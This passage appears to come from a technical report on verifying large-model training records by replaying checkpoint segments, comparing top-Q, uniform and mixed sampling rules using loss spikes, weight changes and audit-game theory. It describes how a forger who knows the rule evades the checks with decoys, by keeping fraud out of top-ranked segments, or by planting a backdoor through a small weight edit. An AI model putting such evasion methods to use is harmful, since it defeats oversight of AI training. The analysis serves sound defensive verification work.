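A score that compares each step with the whole run suits fine-tuning jobs of 100 or 200 steps, but in a long run the early steps differ from the rest even when the run is honest. In *OPEN-1B*, nearly two thirds of the steps with a gradient norm above 1 were among the first 1,300 of 80,957. *K2-Horizon* therefore compared each loss with the median of a trailing window covering 1% of the run, and counted only increases.

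Adding up signals can also count the same event twice. In the largest *K2-Horizon* model, a high gradient norm raised the odds of a loss spike only within the next ten steps, so the high norm may have been part of the spike itself. A verifier that sees high scores on both signals may therefore not have two separate reasons for suspicion.

### How often honest runs raise a flag

The *K2-Horizon* team counted a loss spike whenever the loss rose more than five scale units above its recent median. They saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps. The largest model, with 375 billion parameters, trained for 210,000 steps in its first phase, or about 840 segments between checkpoints. The final record of this phase contains 83 spikes. If each spike fell in a different segment, about 99 in every 1,000 segments would be flagged. The same calculation gives 74 for the second phase, and between 7 and 92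 for the five smaller models.

A stricter threshold removes only some of these flags, since half of the first-phase spikes peaked above about 17 units and the largest reached about 950. Longer segments make the problem worse. The team deleted most of its checkpoints during training, usually keeping one every 5,000 steps. A verifier with only those checkpoints would have 42 first-phase segments with an average of two spikes each, so a spike would hardly distinguish one segment from another.

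An event that occurs on few steps can still affect many segments. After the first 1,300 steps of *OPEN-1B*, the gradient norm exceeded 1 on 0.16% of steps, or about 127 steps. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, up to 16% of segments could contain one of these steps and be flagged.

Rollbacks are also frequent. *K2-Horizon* reports rolling its largest model back past the latest checkpoint 40 times in 450,000 steps, usually after a spike. One of these rollbacks went back 4,217 steps. At one point, the run resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times before a deeper rollback allowed it to continue. The abandoned attempts contained another 184 spikes in the first phase alone. A verifier should therefore score only the chain of segments that led to the final model, but require the developer to account for the abandoned branches.

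Replay may clear many honest spikes, because a spike that recurs under replay supports the record. At another point in the same run, six attempts from one checkpoint reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked there or within a few steps. The sixth did not, so a replay can fail to reproduce a genuine spike when the software does not reproduce results exactly.

Hardware failures interrupt large runs even when the training is stable. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a job on about 32,000 GPUs, with hardware causing 78% of them. If each server holds eight GPUs, that is about nine interruptions a day. They put the failure rate for 100,000 GPUs at one every 18 minutes. If each failure meant a restart, a verifier could learn almost nothing from restarts at that scale. On a much smaller cluster of 504 GPUs, Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026)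 records 17 failures in 55 days. It also cites an older figure for Meta's Llama 3 of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

Silent data corruption is a harder case, in which a faulty chip produces a wrong number without reporting an error and training continues from it. A replay on healthy hardware would not reproduce the result, so the segment is invalid although the developer did nothing wrong. Salpekar and colleagues attributed 37 of the interruptions they counted to silent corruption and other numerical errors, and traced all 37 to seven machines. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than ten million. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that, in older runs, Meta blamed silent corruption for six interruptions to Llama 3, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini.

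According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's training system immediately replayed any step with suspicious metrics. It replayed about 0.25% of steps for this reason, and 6% of those replays found real corruption. So about 94% of the alarms were false, even though Google had direct access to the machines and no one was trying to deceive its engineers.

### What false flags cost the verifier

Suppose a run has 1,000 segments, two of them invalid, and the verifier can replay 20. Both invalid segments are flagged, and the verifier draws all 20 replays uniformly at random from the flagged segments. The usual detection formula then applies, with the number of flagged segments in place of N.

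| Honest segments with a flag | Size of flagged group | Chance of catching at least one invalid segment |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 32 | 86.7% |
| 100 | 102 | 35.5% |
| 300 | 302 | 12.8% |
| Uniform draw from all 1,000 | – | 3.96% |

Every row assumes the same fraud and a signal that always flags it, so the rows differ only in how many honest segments are also flagged. If loss spikes were the only signal and occurred at the rate seen in the first phase of the largest *K2-Horizon* model, the verifier would be near the middle row. Adding signals may catch more kinds of fraud, but it also increases the number of flagged segments.

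The verifier can flag fewer segments as suspicious by accounting for planned events. Before training, the developer declares the batch-size schedule, the learning-rate schedule and any point where they will average checkpoints or reset the optimizer. The verifier then scores only departures from the plan. A segment whose signals the plan explains should still have the ordinary chance of selection. If that chance dropped to zero, a developer could hide fraud in the segments with planned resets.

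### Cheap checks that can reject a run

In Xia and colleagues' scheme, the score is used only to choose which segments to replay, so a false flag wastes a replay but does the developer no harm. When a check can reject a run without replay, a false alarm can get an honest run rejected, and checking every segment makes this more likely. If a check wrongly fails one honest segment in 1,000, and the failures are independent, an honest run of 1,000 segments has a 63% chance of at least one failure. To keep that chance to 1%, the check must fail no more than about one honest segment in 100,000, and loss spikes occur in honest runs far more often than that.

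Exact comparisons can meet the standard. One is to check that each segment's opening checkpoint has the same fingerprint as the previous segment's closing checkpoint. Another is to check the recorded data for a step against the data that step should have used. Anyone can do this for *OPEN-1B*, because its data order depends only on the random seed and the list of source files. *SciCheck*'s protocol lacks the first check. It does not require the committed segments to form one continuous run, so a developer could commit segments from one run and submit the model from another. Adding the fingerprint check would prevent this without any training computation.

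Choi and colleagues developed a statistical test that works on every segment. Just after a model trains on some data, it predicts those data slightly better than similar data it has never seen. They measure this memorization as the average loss on held-out data minus the loss on the training example. In an honest record, the score for a segment's data is highest, on average, at that segment's closing checkpoint and then declines. Invented checkpoints between two real ones lack this pattern. If two runs have been joined, the model after the join shows no memorization of the data that supposedly came before it.

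The same idea gives an upper limit on how much declared data the developer left out. For each example, the verifier measures how much the memorization score rose during the segment. By definition, a tenth of the held-out examples fall in the bottom tenth of held-out rises, while examples that the model trained on seldom do. Skipped examples behave like held-out ones, so if the developer skipped a share κ of the segment, at least κ × 10% of the segment's examples should, on average, land in that bottom tenth. If only 2% do, the developer skipped at most about a fifth. A higher percentage does not prove that anything is missing, so Choi and colleagues use it as a reason to replay the segment.

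The memorization tests need only 1% of the data and no training, and they use about 1.3% of the original run's compute. That is a small amount for checking every segment, but in a run of 1,000 equal segments it would be enough to replay 13. The memorization effect also seems to weaken near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. The tests can't detect undeclared data, because the verifier has no copy to test. The weight change may reveal a large addition in a few segments, and random replays may find additions spread across many. A modest addition to a few segments escapes both checks, and so can a backdoor planted with a small change to the weights.

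*SciCheck* goes further and lets a statistical judge reject a whole run. The verifier first trains a reference model under the same settings, recording figures such as the loss, weight change and gradient norm at every step. The judge then compares this record with the developer's. Its most useful figure is the "effective signal", the square of the average gradient entry divided by the average of the squared entries. Reversing the sign of a random share q of the entries doesn't change their squares but pulls the average towards zero, which multiplies the effective signal by about (1 − 2q)². Reversing 30% of the entries therefore cuts it to about 16% of its honest value, while reversing 10% cuts it only to about 64%.

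The judge rejects a run whose effective signal is below 40% of the reference. In tests on small networks, it rejected every run with 30% or more of the entries reversed. When 10% were reversed, it rejected no runs for two of the three network types and 29% of runs for the third.

*SciCheck* tuned the judge to reject fewer than 5% of honest runs, but with new reference runs the judge rejected between 5.2% and 9.6% on average, depending on the network type. Most of these errors came from a few judges whose single reference run was unusual. When the verifier set the reference run's length to match the developer's number of passes through the data instead of the number of steps, the effective-signal check rejected 8.9% of honest runs of one network type, up from none.

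The judge also depends on figures that the developer reports, so a developer who copies them from a separate honest run will pass. To make this harder, *SciCheck* proposes recomputing the figures during each replay and comparing them with the reported ones. The verifier would then catch false figures in the segments it replays, but the judge would still rely on the developer's figures for the rest. The reference run is also slow. Building the judge and checking one submission took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as retraining the model.

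## Replaying the most suspicious segments first

The simplest way to use a suspicion signal is to rank the segments by it and always replay the ones at the top. Top-Q selection, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this using the size of the weight change between committed checkpoints. The rule is deterministic, so two verifiers with the same record and the same Q would replay the same segments.

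### How top-Q selection works

The verifier first checks the record's opening weights, which must either come with their own training record or look like a fresh random initialization. To check for random initialization, the verifier statistically compares the weights with the distribution the developer claims to have drawn them from. This test is sensitive. Of Jia and colleagues' two image classifiers, one failed it after seven training steps on average and the other after a single step. A thief therefore can't start the record at the stolen model and claim that its weights are random.

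The verifier then measures the distance between each checkpoint and the next. For each epoch, it replays the Q segments with the largest distances and rejects the whole record if any of them fails.

Jia and colleagues chose to replay the largest updates because honest ones tend to be small. A training step that moves the weights too far overshoots the improvement, so engineers set the learning rate to avoid this. But a forger wants to get from random weights to the stolen model with less computation than the original training took, which requires either larger updates or a gap in the record.

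Geometry supports replaying the segments with the largest updates first. If two models are a distance D apart, a record that gets from one to the other in n updates must contain at least one update of size D/n or more. Halving the number of updates doubles this minimum. But in a record with tens of thousands of updates the minimum is tiny, and it applies to both honest and forged records.

The verifier replays E × Q × k training steps in total, where E is the number of epochs and k, in Jia and colleagues' notation, is the number of steps between checkpoints, not the number of invalid segments. The share of training replayed is Q × k divided by the number of steps in an epoch. In a run of 200 epochs with 390 steps each and a checkpoint after every step, the verifier replays 200 of the 78,000 steps (0.26%) if Q is 1, and 1.3% if Q is 5. With a checkpoint every ten steps, these shares rise to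 2.6% and 13% because each replayed segment is ten times as long.

Saving checkpoints less often reduces storage but leaves fewer segments to choose from. Jia and colleagues found that replay errors stayed well below the distance between unrelated models even with one checkpoint per epoch. But each epoch then has only one segment, so a verifier that replays one segment per epoch (Q = 1) replays the entire run.

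The verifier needs every checkpoint in the run to compute the distances used for ranking, but a uniform draw requires only the two checkpoints at the ends of each chosen segment.

Replays also reveal training data to the verifier. Jia and colleagues estimate the share of the dataset that the verifier will see as 1 − (1 − Q × k / S)^E, where S is the number of steps in an epoch. In the example with a checkpoint after every step, the verifier sees 40% of the data with Q at 1 and 92% with Q at 5. These shares are much larger than the share of steps replayed because every epoch goes through the same data in a new order. Replaying the same number of randomly chosen steps would reveal about as much.

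### The test on joined runs

Jia and colleagues tested the rule on the forgery in which a thief joins two genuine training records, one from a new network and one from a stolen network. They used two image classifiers: ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten categories, and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. They trained each for 200 epochs of 390 steps to produce the model that the thief would steal. Then, acting as the thief, they trained the stolen model for one more epoch and trained a new network of the same design from random weights. They varied how long they trained the new network and, each time, compared the jump where the two records joined with the largest honest update.

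The jump was far larger than any honest update, no matter how long they had trained the new network. It was about as large as the distance between two models trained independently on the same data. In a conference poster on the method, Jia and colleagues explain that the stolen model is unconnected to the weights in the honest part of the record. Training the new network for longer takes more computation but doesn't bring it close to the stolen model.

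With Q at 1, the verifier was therefore sure to replay the join. If it had drawn 200 of the 78,000 steps at random, it would have found the join with probability 200/78,000, or 1/390. This probability doesn't depend on the number of epochs, because the budget grows in proportion to the run's length.

Of the 200 replays, 199 checked the largest honest update in an epoch without the join, so a verifier that ranked updates across the whole run could have found the join with one replay. Ranking by epoch is generally safer, because honest updates can be much larger at some stages of training, and updates from those stages could fill the top of a whole-run ranking. But many language models go through their data only about once, so the whole run is one epoch and the verifier has to divide it some other way.

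Choi and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-2, switching from one run to another after the ninth checkpoint, and the weight change jumped there too. Their verifier flags any segment whose weight change differs from its neighbours', rather than replaying a fixed number of segments from the top of a ranking. If a developer secretly adds data to every segment, all the weight changes rise together and the verifier may flag nothing, so Choi and colleagues also replay some segments at random. Top-Q selection would detect the added data without random replays, because it always replays Q segments per epoch and any of them would fail.

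In both tests, the forger did not try to hide the jump. Jia and colleagues did consider a thief who trains the new network with an added penalty for distance from the stolen model. They argued that this would fail because the recorded training method would depend on the final weights before the record had reached them. A forger may have other ways to shrink the jump that this argument does not cover.

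### Updates that the verifier never replays

With Q at 5, the rule gives five of the 390 updates in each epoch an inclusion probability of 1 and the other 385 a probability of 0. Over the whole run, the verifier replays 1,000 of the 78,000 updates. Any rule that beats uniform selection on some placements of fraud must do worse on others, and here the difference is as large as possible. The table compares the two rules on three forged records, assuming that replaying an invalid update always exposes it.

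| Forged record of 78,000 updates | Chance of detection with top-Q selection, Q = 5 | Chance of detection with 1,000 uniform draws |
|---|---|---|
| One invalid update, the largest in its epoch | 100% | 1.3% |
| 230 invalid updates, none among the five largest in its epoch | 0% | 95% |
| 77,000 invalid updates, none among the five largest in its epoch | 0% | Almost 100% |

A fraud can go undetected this way even if the developer has never heard of the rule. For example, top-Q selection ranks a skipped update last. A score that also treats unusually small changes as suspicious may not solve the problem. In tests by Xia and colleagues, the high-scoring group held only 1 of 15 skipped updates.

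The risk is greater with a developer who has studied the rule. Jia and colleagues saw that someone who knew Q could exploit it, more easily if Q was small. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) confirmed this on the same two image classifiers in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. When the forger knew that Q was 5, the verifier selected only valid updates.

In their original paper, Jia and colleagues suggested three remedies: a larger Q, some randomly chosen replays, and periodic tests of the model's performance.

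A larger Q helps mainly if the developer doesn't expect it. Raising Q from 5 to 39 would mean replaying 10% of the training, and 351 of the 390 updates in each epoch would still have no chance of selection. A developer who learned the new Q could plan around it as before. Jia and colleagues also suggest that the law could set Q, in which case every developer would know it.

Replaying more updates also raises the chance of rejecting an honest record. If one valid update in 1,000 fails by chance, raising Q from 1 to 5 increases an honest run's risk of rejection from 18% to 63%. The real risk could be higher because the rule always picks the largest updates. Jia and colleagues assumed that the noise has the same distribution at every step, which Fang and colleagues call an oversimplification. In the original tests, replay error rose sharply at the highest learning rate, where training was unstable.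 A tolerance that suits typical updates may therefore be too strict for the largest ones, but loosening it would make forgery easier.

Performance tests take little compute because they require no replay. They rely on the assumption that a developer who distorts a run to steer the selection will probably damage the model and lower its accuracy. But Choi and colleagues forged a record with no visible irregularity in its loss on held-out data.

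Of these remedies, only random replays give every update some chance of being selected. A verifier that adds them to top-Q selection uses a mixed rule.

### Representative subsets

Fang and colleagues also describe when a verifier can check only part of a record and reach the same verdict as if it had replayed everything. They call a subset of the updates representative if it contains at least one invalid update whenever the full record does. If every update in such a subset passes, the whole record is free of invalid updates, and if any update fails, the verifier is right to reject the record as false.

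The full set of updates is always representative, but replaying it saves no work. Fang and colleagues assume that a smaller representative subset exists. Their definition makes this assumption easy to satisfy, since in any record with invalid updates, one of those updates is a representative subset by itself. The hard part is finding such a subset with less computation than a full replay takes.

When a record has exactly one invalid update, a subset is representative only if it includes that update. A rule that guarantees a representative subset therefore has to identify the invalid update before replaying anything. Ranking updates by size does this only if the invalid update is always among the largest in its epoch. A join between unrelated runs meets that condition, but a skipped update doesn't, and a segment that replaces declared data with undeclared data may not.

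Also, neither the size of an update nor the fact that it passes replay shows whether other updates are valid. If a developer tampers with the weights once and then trains honestly, the later segments with the largest weight changes will all pass despite the earlier tampering.

A few updates could represent the rest only if they depended on the rest in some way that replay could detect. Fang and colleagues describe two kinds of update that might qualify, those the run needed to reach its final state and those that could not exist if the earlier updates were wrong. To find either kind, the verifier would need a measure that accounts for the relationships between several updates, whereas top-Q selection uses only the size of each individual update. Researchers who study training algorithms have worked on similar questions without settling them, so Fang and colleagues leave the choice of a representative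 subset as an open problem.

They warn that other shortcuts that ignore representativeness may have similar weaknesses. A better suspicion score alone would not fix top-Q selection. A score that combines loss change, gradient norm and weight change may rank more kinds of fraud near the top, but if the verifier replays only the top of the ranking, the rest of the run still has no chance of selection.

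A random sample isn't representative either, but the guarantee it gives doesn't depend on any relationship between updates.

### When it helps to catch careless fraud

A rule that takes 0.26% of the training compute and catches careless forgers may still be worth using, depending on who is likely to cheat, what they know, and how many segments they would have to falsify.

The rule is easiest to justify when nobody is trying to deceive the verifier. Jia and colleagues also intended their method for owners who spread a model's training across many machines run by other people, some of which may return wrong results because of hardware faults. These faults don't change in response to the selection rule. A fault that badly corrupts the weights will probably produce one of the largest weight changes in its epoch, which leads the verifier to replay that segment. Smaller errors can still go unnoticed.

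Top-Q selection also makes sense when a cheater needs only one false segment and doesn't know the selection rule. With the same budget of 200 replays, a uniform draw catches a single invalid update only 0.26% of the time, so a verifier loses very little by giving up that chance for near-certain detection of crude joins. This situation could arise in an ownership dispute if the thief sealed a forged record before anyone announced how the verifier would choose segments.

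The trade-off is much worse when the fraud covers many segments and the cheater knows the rule. A developer's risk grows with the amount they fake under Zhao and colleagues' random checks, but under a known top-Q rule, faking every unselected update is as safe as faking one. If the reward is again twice the cost of training and there is no fine, an honest developer's profit equals one training cost. A developer who can pass by doing only 1.3% of the work makes about 1.99 training costs, minus the cost of faking the rest of the record. The rule would not deter a developer whose only motive is to save money.

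Replaying the most suspicious segments first could also give the verifier false confidence. Suppose 100 developers submit records and ten of them are forged. If five of the forgers made crude joins and five planned around the rule, the verifier rejects five records, and about 5% of those that pass are forged. If all ten planned around the rule, every record passes and 10% of them are forged. But every record would also pass if the rule had deterred everyone from cheating, so the verifier can't tell the two cases apart. With random draws, a long series of clean audits would at least be good evidence that large-scale fabrication is rare.

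False confidence is most dangerous in enforcing laws and treaties, where Shavit allows for a developer willing to pay double the cost of a forbidden training run to keep it hidden. Such a developer can afford to study a published rule closely. Keeping the rule secret might help while the secrecy lasts. A regulator that relied on top-Q selection with Q at 5 could truthfully announce that every run had passed, even though the replays had covered only 1.3% of the updates and the developers had known in advance which ones.

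However, a forger who avoids top-Q selection to save work has to leave many smaller updates invalid. If only the five selected updates in each epoch are valid, a single replay drawn at random from the whole run has a 98.7% chance of testing an invalid update, and will expose the forgery if the tolerance is tight enough. But if the developer needs only one small false update, the same replay has a 1 in 78,000 chance of finding it.

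## Designing a rule that mixes random and suspicion-weighted draws

Top-Q selection almost always catches a crude join but never catches fraud that stays out of the top ranks. Uniform selection has some chance of catching either. A verifier who doesn't know which kind of cheater produced a record can split the replays between the two methods, but must then decide how many to give each and how strongly to favour high-scoring segments.

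### Forms of mixture

The simplest mixture is the split budget that Xia and colleagues used. The verifier draws about four fifths of the replays from a high-scoring group, the top 15% of the run, and the rest uniformly from all the segments not yet picked. With 200 segments and ten replays, that means eight from the top 30 and two from the remaining 192. A segment in the group then has about a 27% chance of being replayed, while any other segment has about a 1% chance. A developer whose invalid segment ranks 30th can therefore escape most of the risk by lowering its score just enough to rank 31st.

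A score-proportional draw with a minimum inclusion probability has no such boundary. The verifier gives every segment the same minimum, m, and shares out the rest of the budget in proportion to the scores:

inclusion probability of segment i = m + (s − N × m) × score of i / sum of all scores

If m is 2.5% in the same run, the minimum accounts for five replays on average, and the verifier allocates the other five according to the scores. If five invalid segments all score close to zero and the verifier decides independently whether to replay each segment, the chance of catching at least one of them is about 12%.

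However, a few extreme scores can use up most of the budget. In the nine-step series that illustrated the score formula, one honest loss spike accounts for 76% of the total score and the skipped update for only 14%. The formula can also give a segment a probability above 1. The verifier can prevent this by capping the probability at 1 and redistributing the excess, or by using ranks instead of scores.

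The verifier can also replay a few extreme segments every time and draw the rest uniformly, one of the remedies Jia and colleagues suggested for top-Q selection. Suppose it always replays the two segments with the largest weight changes and draws the other eight from the remaining 198. This always catches a single crude join. If the join is in the group, the split budget catches it 27% of the time, and uniform selection catches it 5% of the time. If five segments are invalid and none is in the top two, the verifier still has an 18.8% chance of catching at least one, compared with 22.8% under uniform selection.

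Always replaying the segments with the highest suspicion scores takes little compute and defends against fraud that produces an unmistakable outlier. Splitting the replay budget between random and suspicion-weighted draws suits fraud that only tends to score high, such as training at the wrong learning rate, because the invalid segments may rank below several honest ones.

If the verifier always replays a fixed number of segments with the largest weight changes, a developer can hide an invalid segment by adding decoys, which are valid segments with even larger weight changes. The verifier could instead replay every segment whose weight change exceeds a fixed threshold. Decoys couldn't displace a segment above the threshold, but the number of replays would depend on the run, and an honest run with dozens of such segments could exhaust the replay budget.

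### The detection formula for a split budget

Let h be the number of segments in the high-scoring group and c the number of those that are invalid. The verifier first draws a segments from the group, then b from all segments not yet picked, for a total of s = a + b.

The draw from the group misses if all a segments come from the h − c valid ones there, which has probability C(h − c, a) / C(h, a). If it misses, N − a segments remain and all k invalid ones are still among them. The uniform draw then misses with probability C(N − a − k, b) / C(N − a, b). The fraud escapes only if both draws miss, so the detection probability is

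1 − [C(h − c, a) / C(h, a)] × [C(N − a − k, b) / C(N − a, b)]

If the group has fewer than *a* valid segments, the first draw always includes an invalid one, so the detection probability is 1.

Suppose k = 5 of N = 200 segments are invalid and the verifier replays s = 10. It draws eight at random from a group of h = 30 suspicious segments, then two from the 192 segments not yet drawn. If three of the invalid segments are in the group, the first eight draws all miss with probability (22 × 21 × 20) / (30 × 29 × 28), or 0.3793. The last two then both miss with probability (187 × 186) / (192 × 191), or 0.9485. The probability that all ten miss is the product, 0.3598, so the verifier detects the fraud 64.02% of the time. If none of the invalid segments is in the group, only the last two draws can find one, and the detection probability falls to 5.15%.

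The table gives results for other splits of the ten replays. The last column shows the share of cheaters that would have to be careless for each split to match uniform selection on average.

| Draws from the group | Uniform draws | Detection, three of five in the group | Detection, none in the group | Break-even share of careless cheaters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 71.9% | 0% | 32% |
| 8 | 2 | 64.0% | 5.2% | 30% |
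| 5 | 5 | 50.3% | 12.3% | 28% |
| 2 | 8 | 34.5% | 18.8% | 26% |
| 0 | 10 | 22.8% | 22.8% | – |

Capture rates of three in five and none in five are both realistic. Xia and colleagues measured the first for a fourfold learning rate and, in two runs out of three, the second for skipped updates. The score can help even when capture is low. With eight and two draws, a single invalid segment in the group gives a detection probability of 30.5%, which is higher than under uniform selection. But if the ranking were no better than chance, the group would contain none of the five invalid segments about 44% of the time. Averaged over all placements, the split would then have the same detection probability as a uniform draw, as would any other rule with ten replays.

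The verifier also has to choose the size of the group. Reducing it from 30 segments to 15 raises detection from 64% to 93% if all three invalid segments stay in it. If only one does, detection is still 56%. Shrinking the group doesn't help a cheater who can already keep every invalid segment out of the larger one, because only the uniform draws can find fraud outside the group. The risk is that segments with honest spikes could fill the smaller group and push out invalid segments that a careless cheater left in the larger one.

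### How many cheaters have to be careless

Suppose a share w of cheaters are careless and leave three of their five invalid segments in the group, while the rest are adaptive and leave none. With eight and two draws, the verifier catches 64.02% of the careless cheaters and 5.15% of the adaptive ones. This gives the same average as uniform selection when

64.02w + 5.15(1 − w) = 22.83

so w is (22.83 − 5.15) / (64.02 − 5.15), or about 30%. With five and five draws, it is (22.83 − 12.30) / (50.32 − 12.30), or about 28%. Above these shares, the split catches more cheaters than uniform selection does.

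In this example, splitting the replays is best only when between about 25% and 41% of cheaters are careless. Below that range, uniform selection catches the most cheaters. Above it, the verifier would catch the most by spending all ten replays on the group. Even within the range, the best split beats the better of these two extremes by no more than about 1.5 percentage points.

A verifier who knew the share would therefore rarely gain much from mixing. The stronger reason to mix is that the verifier doesn't know it. Drawing only from the group risks catching no adaptive cheaters, while drawing only uniformly lowers detection of careless ones by 49 points. Compared with the best rule for each type, five draws of each kind lower detection by about 11 points for adaptive cheaters and 22 for careless ones.

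The average matters most to a verifier that audits many developers and cares about how many frauds get through, such as a marketplace for fine-tuning jobs. A treaty inspector may face a single state with skilled engineers and a copy of the rule. Even if nine out of ten cheaters elsewhere are careless, the inspector can infer little about this state from that. The inspector cares about the chance of catching this particular opponent, which is 22.8% with uniform draws and 5.2% with the eight-and-two split.

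The inspector could instead read w as the probability that this particular opponent is careless. The eight-and-two split would then make sense if that probability were above 30%, but a probability that high would be hard to defend for a government that had negotiated the rule. If an adaptive cheater does ten times as much harm as a careless one, the split breaks even only when 81% of cheaters are careless.

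These comparisons all assume ten replays. If the verifier can run a few more, the choice is easier. Keeping the ten uniform draws and always replaying the two segments with the largest weight changes as well guarantees detection of a single crude join. The chance of catching five well-hidden invalid segments stays at about 23%. The two extra replays add a fifth to the replay work if the segments are of equal length. A verifier who has to resist adaptive cheaters can therefore first set the number of uniform draws, based on the smallest fraud worth catching, and then decide how many replays of suspicious segments to add.

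### How the two parts reinforce each other

So far, the number of invalid segments has been the same under every rule. But when a forgery has to move the weights a long way, the rule can force the cheater to leave more invalid segments.

If the verifier always replays the segments with the largest weight changes, a forger can avoid those checks only by moving the weights at most some distance T in each invalid segment. Covering the distance D between two unrelated models then takes at least D/T invalid segments, and the random draws can expose any of them. The table shows the effect in a run of 1,000 segments with 20 uniform draws.

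| Invalid segments among 1,000 | Chance that 20 uniform draws catch at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 18.4% |
| 20 | 33.5% |
| 50 | 64.5% |
| 100 | 88.1% |

If the jump at a join is 50 times T, the forger has to spread it over at least 50 segments to avoid a certain replay, which raises the chance that the random draws catch it from 2% to 64.5%. If the rule used only random draws, the forger would keep the single jump and the draws would miss it 98% of the time. The forger could avoid replay entirely by spreading the jump out if the rule had no random draws.

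The verifier can lower T by replaying more of the largest changes. Halving T in this example would force the forger to leave 100 invalid segments and raise detection to 88%. But replaying more of the largest changes won't bring T far below the size of an ordinary honest change. The forger can raise T by making the changes in genuine segments larger, for instance with a higher learning rate. The verifier can guard against this by agreeing on the learning-rate schedule with the trainer before training.

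The argument fails when the fraud doesn't need to move the weights far. A developer who skips an update leaves the weights where they were, so there is no jump to spread out. The number of invalid segments then depends on how much work the developer wants to avoid. Skipping work in 100 of the 1,000 segments carries an 88% risk of detection, all of it from the random draws. The risk is 2% for skipping work in one segment, training on one forbidden batch, or planting a backdoor with a small edit to the weights. If the verifier can replay only 20 segments, each replay it moves from random draws to segments with large weight changes lowers the chance of finding these frauds.

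### How steep the weights should be

When suspicion scores directly set each segment's probability of being replayed, the verifier has to decide how quickly that probability should rise with the score. If one segment's score is nine times another's, the verifier could replay it nine times as often or three times as often, or it could always replay the segments with the highest scores.

In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, Press (2009) studied a similar problem in security screening. One person in a population of N is a wrongdoer, and each person i has a known prior probability pᵢ of being that person. Each check picks person i with probability qᵢ. The screeners keep no record of earlier checks, so they may pick the same innocent person repeatedly, as happens to frequent travellers at airports.

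If person i is the wrongdoer and each check selects them with probability q, the search takes 1/q checks on average. The overall average is the sum of p/q across the population, where p is each person's probability of being the wrongdoer. Uniform checks set every q to 1/N and give an average of N. Setting q equal to p also gives N, because each of the N terms is then 1. Checking people in proportion to suspicion is no faster than checking uniformly because screeners repeatedly check the same innocent people with high p. The average is lowest when q is proportional to the square root of p, so someone nine times as suspicious gets three times as many checks. Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, give a short proof using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

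But a replay verifier doesn't have to draw the same segment twice. Hoogstrate and Klaassen show that when searchers can list all the items and inspection always reveals the culprit, the best plan is to inspect the items in descending order of prior probability. In one of their examples, a ship carries 5,000 containers, one of which holds contraband. Customs officers can inspect the containers in order of risk if they can unload them all first, but not if they have to decide about each one as it leaves the ship. A verifier with a complete set of sealed records can follow this order too, because it can choose any segment at any time.

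A replay budget is also fixed, so the chance of finding the fraud before the replays run out matters more than the average time to find it. Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, makes this objection to Press's use of the result for airports, where screeners may have only one chance to stop an attack. In Meng's example, with 880 passengers, 220 checks and fairly informative prior probabilities, the attacker escapes 75% of the time under uniform checks, 33.75% under square-root weighting, and 15% if the screeners check the 220 most suspicious passengers.

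Meng also points out that Press's formula can give probabilities above 1 when screeners check more than one person. In the corrected version, screeners always check the most suspicious people and apply square-root weighting to the rest.

The two problems have different answers even when the suspicions are the same. Suppose exactly one of a run's 100 segments is invalid, and ten segments are each nine times as likely to be the invalid one as any of the other 90. Those ten together have a 50% chance of containing it. The last two columns are calculated for replaying ten different segments.

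| Rule | Average checks to find the invalid segment, with repeats | Detection if the priors are right | Detection if the cheater picks the least-watched segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| Square root of suspicion | 80 | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| Proportional to suspicion | 100 | 27.8% | 5.6% |
| Always the ten most suspicious | No finite average | 50% | 0% |

Square-root weighting is best only in the second column, which describes Press's problem. In the third column, detection rises as the rule favors suspicious segments more strongly, and always replaying the ten most suspicious segments is best. Press's result therefore doesn't justify gentle weights for replay. The reason to use them is the case in the last column, where a cheater who knows the rule can put the fraud in the segments the verifier is least likely to replay.

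If a fifth of the cheaters are careless, meaning that their fraud follows the priors, all four rules catch the same share of cheaters on average. The steepest rule catches the most on average if more than a fifth are careless, and uniform selection does if fewer are. With only one invalid segment, the rules in between are never better than both extremes, so they are useful only as a hedge.

Press's assumption would be closer to the truth if a developer committed the same fraud at the same point in run after run, and the verifier kept no record of earlier draws and cared only about catching the fraud eventually. Even then, Meng shows that the rule with the lowest chance of escape approaches uniform selection as the number of rounds grows. In the airport example, square-root weighting leaves a higher chance of escape than uniform checks from the fifteenth round onwards.

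Another difficulty is that suspicion scores are not prior probabilities, which Hoogstrate and Klaassen assume the searchers know exactly. To turn scores into probabilities, a verifier would need to know how often fraud and honest training each produce a given score, and a cheater can change how often fraud produces it.

### What audit games say about randomising

Economists and computer scientists model this kind of contest as an audit game. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) describes an auditor who can inspect one of n targets, such as a hospital checking whether an employee looked at patient records without good reason. The auditor commits to a probability of inspecting each target and to a punishment for anyone caught. The adversary learns both and attacks the target with the best expected payoff. Blocki and colleagues chose this order because they want audits, like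 encryption, to work even when everyone knows the method.

Apart from some special cases, the best plan provably makes the adversary indifferent among all the targets that the auditor might inspect. Otherwise the auditor could do better by moving some inspection probability away from a target the adversary already didn't want to attack. The plan leaves a target uninspected only if the adversary would gain no more by attacking it than by attacking the others.

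Suppose a cheater gains g from an undetected invalid segment but, if caught, loses that gain and pays a fine F. If the verifier replays the segment with probability π, the cheater's expected payoff is (1 − π)g − πF. Suppose also that 100 segments are worth one unit each to the cheater, another 100 are worth two, the fine is eight and the verifier has 20 replays. The verifier minimizes the cheater's best expected payoff by giving each low-value segment a 5.3% chance of replay and each high-value one a 14.7% chance. The expected payoff is then about 0.53 units for either kind. With only ten replays, the verifier should use them all on the high-value segments, which lowers the expected payoff from each to one unit, the same as from an unchecked low-value segment.

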